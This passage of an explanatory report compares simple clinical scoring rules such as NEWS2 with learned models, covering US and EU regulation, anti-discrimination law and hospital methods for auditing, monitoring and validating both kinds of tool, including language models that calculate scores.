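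The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured how well they did without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline in performance may disappear once the tool is gone. Their trial also excluded growths smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding them. A hospital where AI is sometimes unavailable is closer to the Polish case, and it should check how well its doctors do without it.

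Neither study provides evidence about scoring rules, but a rule leaves more of the work to the clinician than a learned model does. A specialist using the seizure score still has to find the abnormal patterns in the tracing, and a doctor using the Ottawa rules still has to examine the ankle. Both keep practising the skills they need to notice a wrong input, even if a computer adds up the points.

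## What the law requires of each

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from US medical device rules, provided that a health professional can review the basis of its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, revised its interpretation of this exemption twice in January 2026. In the European Union, the rules that apply depend on whether software has a medical purpose and, separately, whether it counts as artificial intelligence.

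### The four American criteria

Software escapes the device rules only if it meets all four criteria in the Act, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains one by one:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
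3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or gives the professional recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the professional does not mainly rely on the software.

The first criterion rules out deep networks that read scans, heart tracings or tissue slides. It also rules out software that analyses a pattern, which the FDA defines as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, while a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information. Routine vital signs taken at separate encounters generally don't count as a pattern. The FDA admits a continuum between medical information and patterns.

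Software can meet the first criterion and still use what a person has found in an image or signal. A program that adds up the 2HELPS2B seizure score after a specialist has read the EEG would pass, but one that read the EEG itself would fail.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA asks for less than Rudin, who demands models that people can read. It recommends that developers name the inputs and describe in plain language how they built the algorithm, which data they used and how well it performed in validation. The software should also warn the user if a patient's data are missing or look wrong. The FDA expects this however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary. A boosted-tree model with good documentation could therefore meet the criterion, while a seven-line score could fail it if the seller hid the inputs.

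One of the FDA's examples of failure is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but they do not tell doctors exactly which information it uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. They could disclose all of this without publishing the model's weights. But a list of influential variables is an added explanation, and such explanations have done little to help doctors catch wrong outputs.

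### Risk scores before and after January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output rather than a recommendation, so software that gave one failed the third criterion, even if it only calculated a published formula. Two lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), point out in their commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA deleted its statement about risk scores on 6 January 2026. On 29 January, the FDA replaced the 6 January version with one that made a minor correction to the wording about urgent decisions.

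Under the new text, the FDA uses enforcement discretion instead of stating that risk scores meet the third criterion. This means it does not intend to enforce the device rules against certain software that still falls under them, provided that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. The FDA can withdraw this policy without any change in the law, so a developer has less security than under a true exemption.

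The FDA's first example is software that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. The FDA would not regulate this software, but it would if the software also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction, or if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

The two exclusions have different purposes. A doctor can't judge a recommendation that depends on a genetic variant whose meaning nobody has established, even if the formula is short and public. With a 24-hour prediction, the doctor may understand every input but have no time to think about them. The FDA also cites automation bias, which it says increases when people have to act urgently.

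The boundary between urgent and non-urgent predictions is unclear. The FDA would allow software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined "time critical". RISKINDEX is hard to classify because it predicts death within 31 days, but doctors in Maastricht saw its output in an emergency department.

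Covington does not consider the new guidance a fundamental move towards deregulation, while Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of safety. Both views are reasonable, because the change hardly affects hospital alarms but frees many calculators used in clinics from FDA review. The QRISK2 fault occurred in a clinic calculator. A regulator's review before sale might not have found the mismatched codes, but under the new policy a similar American calculator would probably not get a review.

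### NEWS on paper, NEWS in software and a learned warning system

The guidance does not mention NEWS. The table applies the FDA's criteria and examples to the tools discussed earlier, so it shows likely answers rather than rulings.

| Tool | Likely position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 on a paper chart | Outside the guidance | It is not software |
| A NEWS2 calculator that a nurse fills in | Probably a device | A high total calls for an urgent decision |
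| Software that works out NEWS2 from the record and alerts staff | A device | The alert supports an urgent decision |
| A learned model that uses the past day's readings and alerts staff | A device | It analyses a pattern and supports an urgent decision |
| A long-term heart risk calculator that uses ordinary findings | The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | The decision is not urgent and the inputs are well understood |
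| A network that reads heart tracings | A device | It analyses a signal |

Two of the FDA's examples of devices closely resemble early warning systems. One analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and raises an alarm. The other analyses hourly oxygen and pulse readings from the patient's record to detect deterioration and alert a professional. The FDA does not consider whether the software uses a points score or a neural network. Another of its examples of a device is software that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke to recommend whether to start a particular drug.

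The calculator is the least certain case. A nurse types in seven readings, and the software shows the total and the response the College recommends. One set of routine vital signs should pass the first criterion. But a total of 7 calls for an emergency assessment, and the FDA holds that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. That reason applies poorly to NEWS2 if reviewing means only redoing a short sum, but better if the nurse has to notice that a patient's beta-blocker is hiding a fast pulse.

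The FDA's definition of a pattern also fits NEWS2 poorly. Once the total reaches 5, observations are taken at least hourly, the same frequency as in the FDA's example. The software's inputs could therefore change within a day from separate vital signs to something close to a pattern, just because the patient got worse, even though the formula still uses only the latest readings.

A learned model such as eCART, which looks back over 24 hours of readings, would probably fail all four criteria, as the FDA's hourly example does. Its maker could still sell it, but would have to follow the device rules, which can include getting FDA clearance first.

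Some far more complex software may be regulated more lightly than a NEWS2 alarm. The FDA's list of software for enforcement discretion includes programs that suggest possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, for a professional to review and revise. A version of MAI-DxO limited to those inputs might qualify if a doctor could review the basis of its suggestions and the decision was not urgent. Covington notes that the guidance does not explain how AI products can meet the criteria or how the FDA will regulate medical chatbots for clinicians. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

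The device rules were written with commercial products in mind, which creates another problem when hospitals build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he thinks the law should not treat these models as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

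### Section 1557 and discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, covers both paper and software tools. It bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, as most hospitals do. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied it to "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these as any automated or non-automated tool that supports clinical decisions. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* gives a triage flowchart as an example. A printed NEWS2 chart would also count.

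Under the rule, a hospital must not discriminate through its use of a tool. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These last two duties took effect on 1 May 2025.

According to the National Law Review, regulators may consider whether a hospital has a process for evaluating its tools, such as asking the developer for information, reading the medical literature or analysing complaints. HHS did not prescribe specific ways to reduce the risk. A hospital does not automatically have to remove a variable, which is sensible because removing age can make a score less fair to old people.

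NEWS shows the limits of a duty based on inputs. A hospital that searched its tools for protected characteristics would flag IEWS, which adds points for age and for being male, but not NEWS, whose fault is that it leaves out age. The general ban still covers both. The search would easily find the kidney formula, which has an explicit race term. But a list of inputs might not have revealed the problem with the care-management algorithm, which favoured White patients because it predicted spending.

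The rule remained in the code in July 2026, although in October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi had struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, which do not include the section on decision tools, and confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

A second change may matter more for these tools. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) says the change is limited to Title VI. However, Section 1557 takes its racial grounds and enforcement procedures from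 Title VI, so HHS now seems less likely to act against a hospital whose tool unintentionally disadvantages Black patients. HHS says it will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intentional discrimination. A formula with an explicit race term should be easier to challenge, because it treats patients differently by race.

### The call to regulate scoring rules

Marzyeh Ghassemi wants regulators to pay more attention to simple scores. She and her colleagues welcomed the Section 1557 rule in a 2024 commentary in *NEJM AI*, and Ghassemi said the rule should lead to fairer versions of the non-AI tools that doctors already use. By the time of the commentary, the FDA had authorised nearly 1,000 AI-enabled devices. MIT News' *AI in health should be regulated, but don’t forget about the algorithms* reports the group's complaint that no regulator oversees clinical risk scores, although 65%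 of American doctors use decision-support tools every month.

The journal's editor, Isaac Kohane, accepted that risk scores are less opaque than AI but said they are only as good as the data and variables behind them. He thinks they should meet the same standards as AI if they affect clinical decisions. The kidney formula supports his view, since nobody was required to look for its fault.

The complaint about missing oversight was slightly overstated in 2024, because the FDA's guidance at the time classed software that produced a risk score as a device. But many such scores were already part of hospitals' record systems, and Maia Hightower, one of Ghassemi's co-authors, said they would be difficult to regulate because they were so numerous and widely used. The FDA's 2026 guidance widened the oversight gap that the commentary described.

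Equal standards would also be hard to apply to a score that nobody sells. No company earns revenue from the NEWS2 chart to fund a regulatory review. A company that builds NEWS2 into software could pay for one, but that review would establish that the software calculates the score correctly, not whether new confusion should add 3 points. Someone, probably the professional body that publishes the formula, would have to take responsibility for it.

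### Calculators and AI in the European Union

In the European Union, software with a medical purpose is usually a medical device, whether or not it uses AI. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software intended for diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment in individual patients. A calculator that works out a patient's heart risk is therefore a medical device, while an electronic copy of a guideline generally is not. The calculator is not exempt just because a doctor can check its calculation.

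The regulation then sorts the software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess the maker's work before software in class IIa or higher can be sold. Software for NEWS2 would probably fall into class IIb or III, since a patient could die if an emergency is missed. Rule 11 applies only to software, so it does not cover the paper chart.

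The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems, roughly meaning software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. The Act's preamble excludes systems based only on rules that people have defined. NEWS2 should therefore be outside the Act, even when a computer adds up the points.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also exclude "classical heuristics" and "simple prediction systems". Classical heuristics are experience-based methods that do not learn from data, such as a chess program with a hand-written method for evaluating positions. A simple prediction system is one whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. The Commission's examples include predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

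Clinical scores fitted to data are harder to classify. RiskSLIM and AutoScore produce scores whose points are derived from patient data, but each finished score is a short sum. It does more than report an average, but far less than a deep network. The guidelines' passage on mathematical optimisation also mentions logistic regression among established methods that can fall outside the definition. If that passage is read broadly, the first version of Epic's sepsis model, a logistic regression, might not be AI, while the second, which uses boosted trees, would be. Yet the guidelines classify early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though people wrote their rules by hand. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such cases.

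The classification matters because AI software that needs an independent assessment as a medical device is "high-risk" under the Act. Article 14 requires its makers to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

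None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act itself, which include the triage of emergency patients. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed putting much medical software in lower risk classes and no longer applying the high-risk duties directly to medical devices.

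If the duties take effect as written, a hospital will have to appoint someone to oversee a learned warning system, but not to oversee NEWS2 software that alerts the same nurses. The Act thus treats automation bias as a problem of AI, though a simple score's alerts could mislead staff too.

### Legibility, automation, urgency or risk of harm

Legibility is a poor test of whether a tool needs any oversight, because a fault can do harm for years even when people can read the formula. A law that exempted readable formulas would have exempted the kidney formula. Lawmakers would also have to decide how readable a formula must be to qualify for the exemption, and the Commission's examples show that this quickly becomes a dispute about statistics.

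Automation matters because software can repeat one error for many patients, as in the QRISK2 case. But a law that covered only software would give hospitals a reason to keep using paper charts, on which staff can make arithmetic mistakes. Section 1557 avoids this problem by covering both.

Urgency has a better justification, since a person in a hurry has less chance to catch a mistake. But using it as the dividing line assumes that people with more time will use it, and they were slow to do so with the kidney formula. The British liver score helps determine who gets a transplant. A committee has plenty of time to review the formula, but a single doctor can do little about the result.

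Risk of harm is a better dividing line than automation, urgency or legibility because it can take account of all three. A tool is more dangerous if its errors are serious, if it affects many people, or if nobody is likely to notice a mistake in time. Automation increases the number of people affected, urgency reduces the chance of noticing a mistake, and legibility increases that chance. By this test, NEWS2 alerts and a learned model's alerts belong in the same category if they lead to the same response. A regulator might still reasonably want more evidence about the model because fewer people can look for its faults.

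Europe's Rule 11 comes closest to this approach, but it ranks tools by the worst possible outcome. That puts too many hospital tools near the top, because almost any decision about a very ill patient could end in death. Regulators could separate these tools better by asking what happens when one is wrong and everyone follows it. If a warning score can only add visits to a nurse's usual rounds, a false alarm wastes time and a missed patient still gets the usual care. But if the hospital uses the same score to cancel rounds for patients with low totals, a missed patient may go unseen for hours, and the score should be controlled much more strictly even though the score itself is the same.

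## Ways to supervise both kinds of tool

A hospital can supervise its tools more closely than the law requires, and much of that supervision is the same for a points score and a neural network. The table shows what a supervisor can do at each of the three levels of oversight.

| Level | Scoring rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the formula | Read every line, question an item or notice a missing one, and propose a correction. Checking the number of points still takes patient data. | Read the list of inputs, the outcome developers trained it to predict and the description of the training patients. Try it on invented patients. Nobody can check the calculation line by line. |
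| Checking a single output | Compare the few readings with the patient, redo the sum and see which findings drove it. | Check the main readings, change one and run the model again. The user sees how the risk changes but not why. |
| Monitoring results | Count alerts and compare totals with outcomes. The hospital can change the alert threshold, but new points usually have to come from a committee. | Count alerts and compare predicted risks with outcomes. The hospital can change the threshold, and the developer can retrain the model, which then needs testing again. |

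A hospital that cannot read a model's formula has to compare the model's outputs with something else, such as a simple score, a clinician's opinion or patient outcomes.

### A scoring rule as the minimum standard

A hospital can refuse to use a learned model unless the model beats a simple score on the hospital's own patients. When Edelson and colleagues tested three commercial models at Yale, only eCART had a higher AUROC than the simple score NEWS.

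The best tool can depend on how many alerts staff have time to answer. *Partial VOROS* (2025) reanalysed the Yale results for NEWS, NEWS2 and the Rothman Index under different limits. NEWS was best if staff could respond to more than 5% of cases. With less capacity, NEWS2 was best if the hospital required a high share of alerts to be correct, and the Rothman Index found more of the deteriorating patients if the hospital accepted a lower share.

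*Using workload capacity indicators to evaluate rule-based early warning tools* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict among four scoring rules, using data from 683,617 admissions to 11 Australian hospitals. NEWS2 had the highest AUROC, but Q-ADDS, a score from Queensland, had a higher positive predictive value at every alert level. Depending on the alert level, NEWS2 produced 1.9 to 5.5 alerts per 100 patient-days, and Between the Flags produced 4.1 to 18. In a hospital with 500 occupied beds, that is 10 to 28 alerts a day for NEWS2 and 21 to 90 for Between the Flags. A hospital should therefore first decide how many alerts its staff can handle, then compare tools at that number.

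The main weakness of this standard is that a poor scoring rule is easy to beat. A seller has an incentive to compare its model with NEWS as published, even though adding age to NEWS might close much of the gap. The hospital should make such simple improvements before comparing the two.

It should also run the comparison as a silent trial on new patients. An NHS project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* began this way, and its researchers used the hidden results to choose the system's settings. Such trials have no standard method, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy and oversee these tools. Two hospitals could therefore run silent trials of the same model and reach different conclusions.

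### The rule for everyone and the model for high scores

A hospital could instead keep NEWS2 for all patients and use a learned model only for those with high totals, since almost all of the model's advantage in the Danish data was in that group. Most decisions would still come from a chart that staff can read, and supervisors would have far fewer opaque outputs to check.

A model that runs only on patients flagged by the score can't help those the score misses. At the Birmingham hospital, a NEWS2 threshold of 5 caught 46% of deteriorations, so a model limited to patients above it would have missed the other 54%. Lowering the threshold passes more of these cases to the model, but if the threshold is low enough, the model effectively screens everyone.

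The hospital also has to test the model separately on patients with high NEWS2 scores, since it may rank them less well than it ranks a whole ward. Until it passes, the safest use is to decide whom the emergency team sees first. Letting it cancel an assessment that NEWS2 requires would remove a safeguard because of a number nobody can check.

### Reviewing the cases where the tools disagree

A hospital can also run both tools on every patient and examine the cases where they disagree. For example, if each tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients and both flag the same 60, they disagree on 80.

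| | Model flags | Model does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Rule flags | 60 | 40 |
| Rule does not flag | 40 | 860 |

The tools disagree about 80 patients (40 + 40), so a reviewer reads 80 records instead of 1,000. At ten minutes each, that takes about 13 hours.

Those 80 records are enough to show which tool found more of the deteriorating patients, because the tools agreed on every other patient. Suppose 8 of the 40 patients flagged only by the model deteriorated, and 3 of the 40 flagged only by the rule. The model then caught five more cases with the same number of alerts. That difference could easily be luck, though a split of 40 to 15 after several more rounds would be much less likely to be. The reviewer can also check what the missed patients have in common. If most of the patients the rule missed were on beta-blockers, the committee that maintains the rule would know what to correct.

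Reviewing cases where the tools disagree will not reveal mistakes that both make. If 9 of the 860 unflagged patients deteriorated, a random sample of 40 unflagged patients would have about a one in three chance of including any of those 9. A better method is to search the records for every death and unplanned transfer to intensive care, then check whether either tool had given a warning.

Reviewers may also favour the tool whose scoring they can follow. They can see why NEWS2 gave a patient 7 points but not why the model gave the same patient a low risk, and they can be persuaded by a reason they can see even when it is wrong. Hiding which tool raised each alert would help reduce this bias. No study seems to have measured how well reviewing cases where the tools disagree works in a hospital.

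If staff want to use the disagreements while patients are still on the ward, they have to decide what to do about the 80 patients whom only one tool flagged. Responding to an alert from either tool means 140 responses instead of 100. Responding only when both tools agree means 60, but those 80 patients get no response.

### Adding the clinician's own estimate

Clinicians and scores can be good at predicting different outcomes. In *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, clinical judgement predicted admission to intensive care within 24 hours better than any early warning score, but predicted death within 24 hours worse than every score except MEWS. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because clinicians decide who goes to intensive care and are partly predicting their own decisions.

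Haimovich, Erion-Barner and colleagues (2026), in *Improving End-of-Life Screening in the Emergency Department With Collaborative Artificial Intelligence*, tested a combination of doctors' judgment and GEST, a learned model that uses laboratory results, vital signs and medical history. At one American hospital, they asked emergency doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient aged 65 or over died within six months, and compared the answers with GEST. Haimovich, Burke and colleagues (2024), in *Geriatric End-of-Life Screening Tool Prediction of 6-Month Mortality in Older Patients*, had tested GEST on 82,371 emergency visits and found that it had a higher net benefit than simply screening patients with a serious diagnosis.

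In the 2026 study, 13.3% of patients died within six months. When the researchers set GEST to the same sensitivity as the doctors (83.8%), its specificity was 61.5%, compared with 50.8% for the doctors. Of every 1,000 patients, each method would flag about 111 of the 133 who died. The doctors would also flag about 427 who survived, and GEST about 334.

Adding the doctor's answer to GEST raised the AUROC only from 0.79 to 0.80, but the average gap between predicted and actual risk fell from 4.2 percentage points to 1. The researchers fitted the combined formula to patients in this study, while GEST already existed, so some of the better calibration may come from the refitting and not from the doctors.

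More usefully, the researchers modelled a pathway in which GEST alone classifies patients at clearly low or high risk, and the doctor answers the question only for those in between. Doctors would need to answer for as few as 5% of patients. This matters because the doctors in the study answered for only 37.6% of eligible patients.

The drawback is that doctors have no part in screening the other 95%, so the model could confidently misclassify a patient with the medical equivalent of Meehl's broken leg, even when a doctor knows about it. A hospital could reduce this risk by letting doctors add a patient to the referral list at any time. It should also collect the doctor's answer before showing the model's, because an answer that the model has already influenced adds little new information.

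### Simple surrogates for complex models

A supervisor can study a complex model by inventing patients, recording the model's output for each one and fitting a short formula to the results. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with three older language models in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. In one experiment, they generated 20,000 patients with varying age, sex, creatinine and race, and asked each model to estimate kidney function. They then fitted a formula of the same form as the standard eGFR equation.

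Two of the three models had learned a race adjustment that kidney specialists had already rejected. The fitted formula for GPT-4 multiplied the estimate by 1.153 if the patient was Black, and the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplied it by 1.227, compared with 1.159 in the withdrawn 2009 equation. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure was only 1.008.

Han and colleagues assigned race at random, so a consistent difference between Black and White patients had to come from the model's response to race. Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS therefore doesn't apply here.

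A surrogate can even be a reasonable score itself. In another experiment, the formula fitted to GPT-4's estimates of heart risk had a concordance index of 0.736 when tested on 357,113 people in Britain. This was 0.010 higher than a standard American risk formula's, though the surrogate also used more risk factors.

But a surrogate is more regular than the model it approximates. The language models' own estimates clustered around certain values and varied when the researchers repeated a question, while the fitted formula changes smoothly with its inputs and always gives the same answer to the same question. A surrogate also covers only the inputs that the researchers thought to vary. It is a good way to look for a suspected fault, but finding none doesn't show that the model is safe.

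### Auditing a medical algorithm

An audit combines several of these checks in a fixed order. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted a general method for auditing AI to medicine. It has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors write down what the tool is for, what good it should do and which outcomes would be unacceptable.
2. Mapping: they trace the path from the patient to the decision, list what could go wrong at each step, and rank the risks by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are.
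3. Collecting documents: they gather earlier test results, descriptions of the data and details of the model.
4. Testing: they examine every known error for patterns, measure accuracy in subgroups, and try to make the model fail by altering its inputs.
5. Reflection: they decide what to change and when to repeat the audit. A developer can retrain the model, while a hospital can add human checks, restrict its use or withdraw it.

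A hospital can do most of this supervision without seeing the model's code. Liu and colleagues think it can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and seeing the outputs. They also consider access to the training images or records a low priority, because a model's errors on its training data reveal little about its errors in use.

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues audited their own network for finding hip fractures on X-rays. On 400 images from Adelaide, half of them with fractures, the network had an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. On 81 images from Stanford, its AUROC was still 0.980.

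At the threshold chosen in Adelaide, however, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0% at Stanford, so the network missed 10 of 40 fractures. It gave many of the fractures lower scores than before but still ranked the images well, so a buyer who looked only at the AUROC would not have seen the problem. The researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to get sensitivity back above 95%, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. They chose the new threshold on the same 81 images, so a hospital would need to confirm it on others.

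A radiologist then reviewed each of the network's ten errors in the Adelaide test. Six patients in the test had bones that already looked abnormal, for example because of Paget's disease, which distorts bone, and the network got three of them wrong. Its error rate was 50% in that group, compared with 2.5% overall. The network also missed a badly displaced fracture that would probably have been obvious to a person.

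Six patients are far too few to measure an error rate, and the researchers present this part of the audit as a search for possible faults. A hospital could still act on the results, for example by sending every X-ray with abnormal bones to a radiologist. The risk audit also found that staff would have trouble detecting most of the possible failures in their normal work, which is a good reason to look for them beforehand.

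Subgroup testing can be applied to simple scoring rules as well as neural networks. Testing NEWS by age group when it was introduced would probably have shown that it underestimated the risk for patients over 80.

### Monitoring calibration and alert load

After a tool goes into use, the hospital can compare predicted and actual outcomes in groups of patients with similar predicted risks. Suppose a model gives 500 patients in one quarter an average risk of 8%. About 40 of them should deteriorate, and chance variation would usually leave the number between 28 and 52. A count of only 25 would suggest that something has changed.

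*A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) turns this comparison into a running test. For each risk group, the software stores four totals: patients, actual events, expected events and expected chance variation. Each new patient updates one group, without any need to revisit old records. In simulations with ten groups, the test detected a model with moderately exaggerated predictions 99% of the time after 2,000 patients. The software has to reset the totals each month or quarter, or years of good results could hide a recent decline.

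For NEWS2, the hospital first has to calculate from its own records the share of patients at each total score who deteriorate, and then track whether those shares change.

Counting alerts takes only a day or two, much less time than checking calibration, because it doesn't require patient outcomes. A sudden rise may mean that patients are sicker, as when COVID-19 arrived, and a sudden fall may mean that the laboratory has stopped sending results to the software. Either change is a reason to investigate, but the count doesn't show whether the alerts are right.

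In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended local validation and monitoring to American hospitals, according to AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) also lists regular checks for bias and asking sellers for their bias data. It is unclear how many hospitals follow such advice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership and for plans to retire failing models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them.

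### When a warning prevents the outcome it predicted

In the example, the hospital expected 40 deteriorations but had 25. The model may overestimate the risk, or staff may have acted on its warnings and prevented 15 deteriorations. The records look the same in both cases. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models whose warnings lead to the most successful treatment may therefore appear to be the least accurate.

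Retraining a model on these records can harm patients. The retrained model would estimate such patients' risk at 25 in 500, or 5%. If the alert threshold is 6%, the alerts stop, staff no longer give the early treatment, and 40 patients deteriorate again. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives the same warning about models that guide treatment, but also advises developers to update their models regularly as patients and care change. Updating is necessary, but it is risky unless the developer accounts for treatment.

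A prediction can also make itself come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model used to decide who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors withhold ECMO from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. The retrained model predicts 0% survival for such patients. Ordinary monitoring would show excellent calibration, even if improvements in ECMO meant many of them could now survive.

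Randomly choosing which wards use the tool would separate its accuracy from its effects, but trials are slow and expensive. Developers can instead build models that estimate a patient's risk under a stated treatment, such as the risk without early fluids. These models need good records of who received treatment and why, and their estimates can mislead if the records omit an important reason. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes using deliberate interventions to test whether predictions are changing outcomes, and includes a version of the test that a supervisor can repeat over time. Ethics would limit which interventions a hospital could use.

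The hospital can also run cheaper checks. It can record whether staff responded to each alert and what they did. It can also compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who are nearly as ill but don't trigger an alert. If the patients just above the threshold deteriorate much less often, the alerts are probably working.

Successful NEWS2 alerts distort the records in the same way, but only a committee can change the score's points, whereas a model that retrains automatically can learn from the distorted records within months without anyone noticing.

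### Language models that work out scores

Language models can diagnose patients, as MAI-DxO does, but a hospital may also want one to calculate an ordinary clinical score from a patient's notes. The hospital then can't be sure that the model followed the scoring rule, even though anyone can read the rule.

MedCalc-Bench tests this skill with 1,100 questions, 20 for each of 55 medical calculators, according to *Medmarks* (2026). Some calculators, such as the HEART score for chest pain, add points, and others use an equation. Each question gives a patient's notes and asks for a specific value.

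Much of the difficulty came from having to remember the formulas. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) gave the model GLM-4.6V the formula along with each question, and its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V got wrong even with some extra guidance. If GPT-5.2 could also answer every question that GLM-4.6V got right, its accuracy would be about 95%.

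In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had one language model write a small program for each calculator in advance. A second model extracted the inputs from each patient's notes, and the program did the arithmetic. This gave the right answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% when the second model, trained for the task, did everything itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write and run code as it worked, scored 86.2% in a separate test.

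Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 came from wrong inputs and 66 from the programs or the way they presented the result. In one input error, the notes mentioned a cholesterol drug but did not say that the patient had high cholesterol. The model did not infer the condition from the drug, so the HEART score came out as 4 instead of 5. In one program error, the code searched for the word "cortisone" and found it inside "hydrocortisone", so it converted the wrong steroid and gave a dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. Each program had passed tests on eight randomly picked examples, but those examples did not cover every branch of the code.

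People make such mistakes too. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in MedCalc-Bench's calculators. One was a misspelling of "disease", so patients with liver disease got no points for it in a score of long-term illness. The error rates above therefore partly reflect faults in the tests, although Zhong and colleagues used a corrected version. Newer models would probably do better.

Later benchmarks are broader. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) covers more than 700 tasks. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) also tests whether a model chooses a suitable calculator and finds the evidence it needs, which matters because a correct calculation doesn't help if the model has chosen the wrong calculator.

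The safest arrangement is for the language model to suggest the inputs, a nurse or doctor to confirm them, and ordinary software to add up the score. For NEWS2, the nurse or doctor would confirm seven readings. About 60 invented patients are enough to test the software completely, because they can cover both sides of every cut-off on the chart and every level of consciousness. A hospital would learn much less from using the same 60 patients to test a language model that adds up the points itself, because the model might give a different answer the next time.
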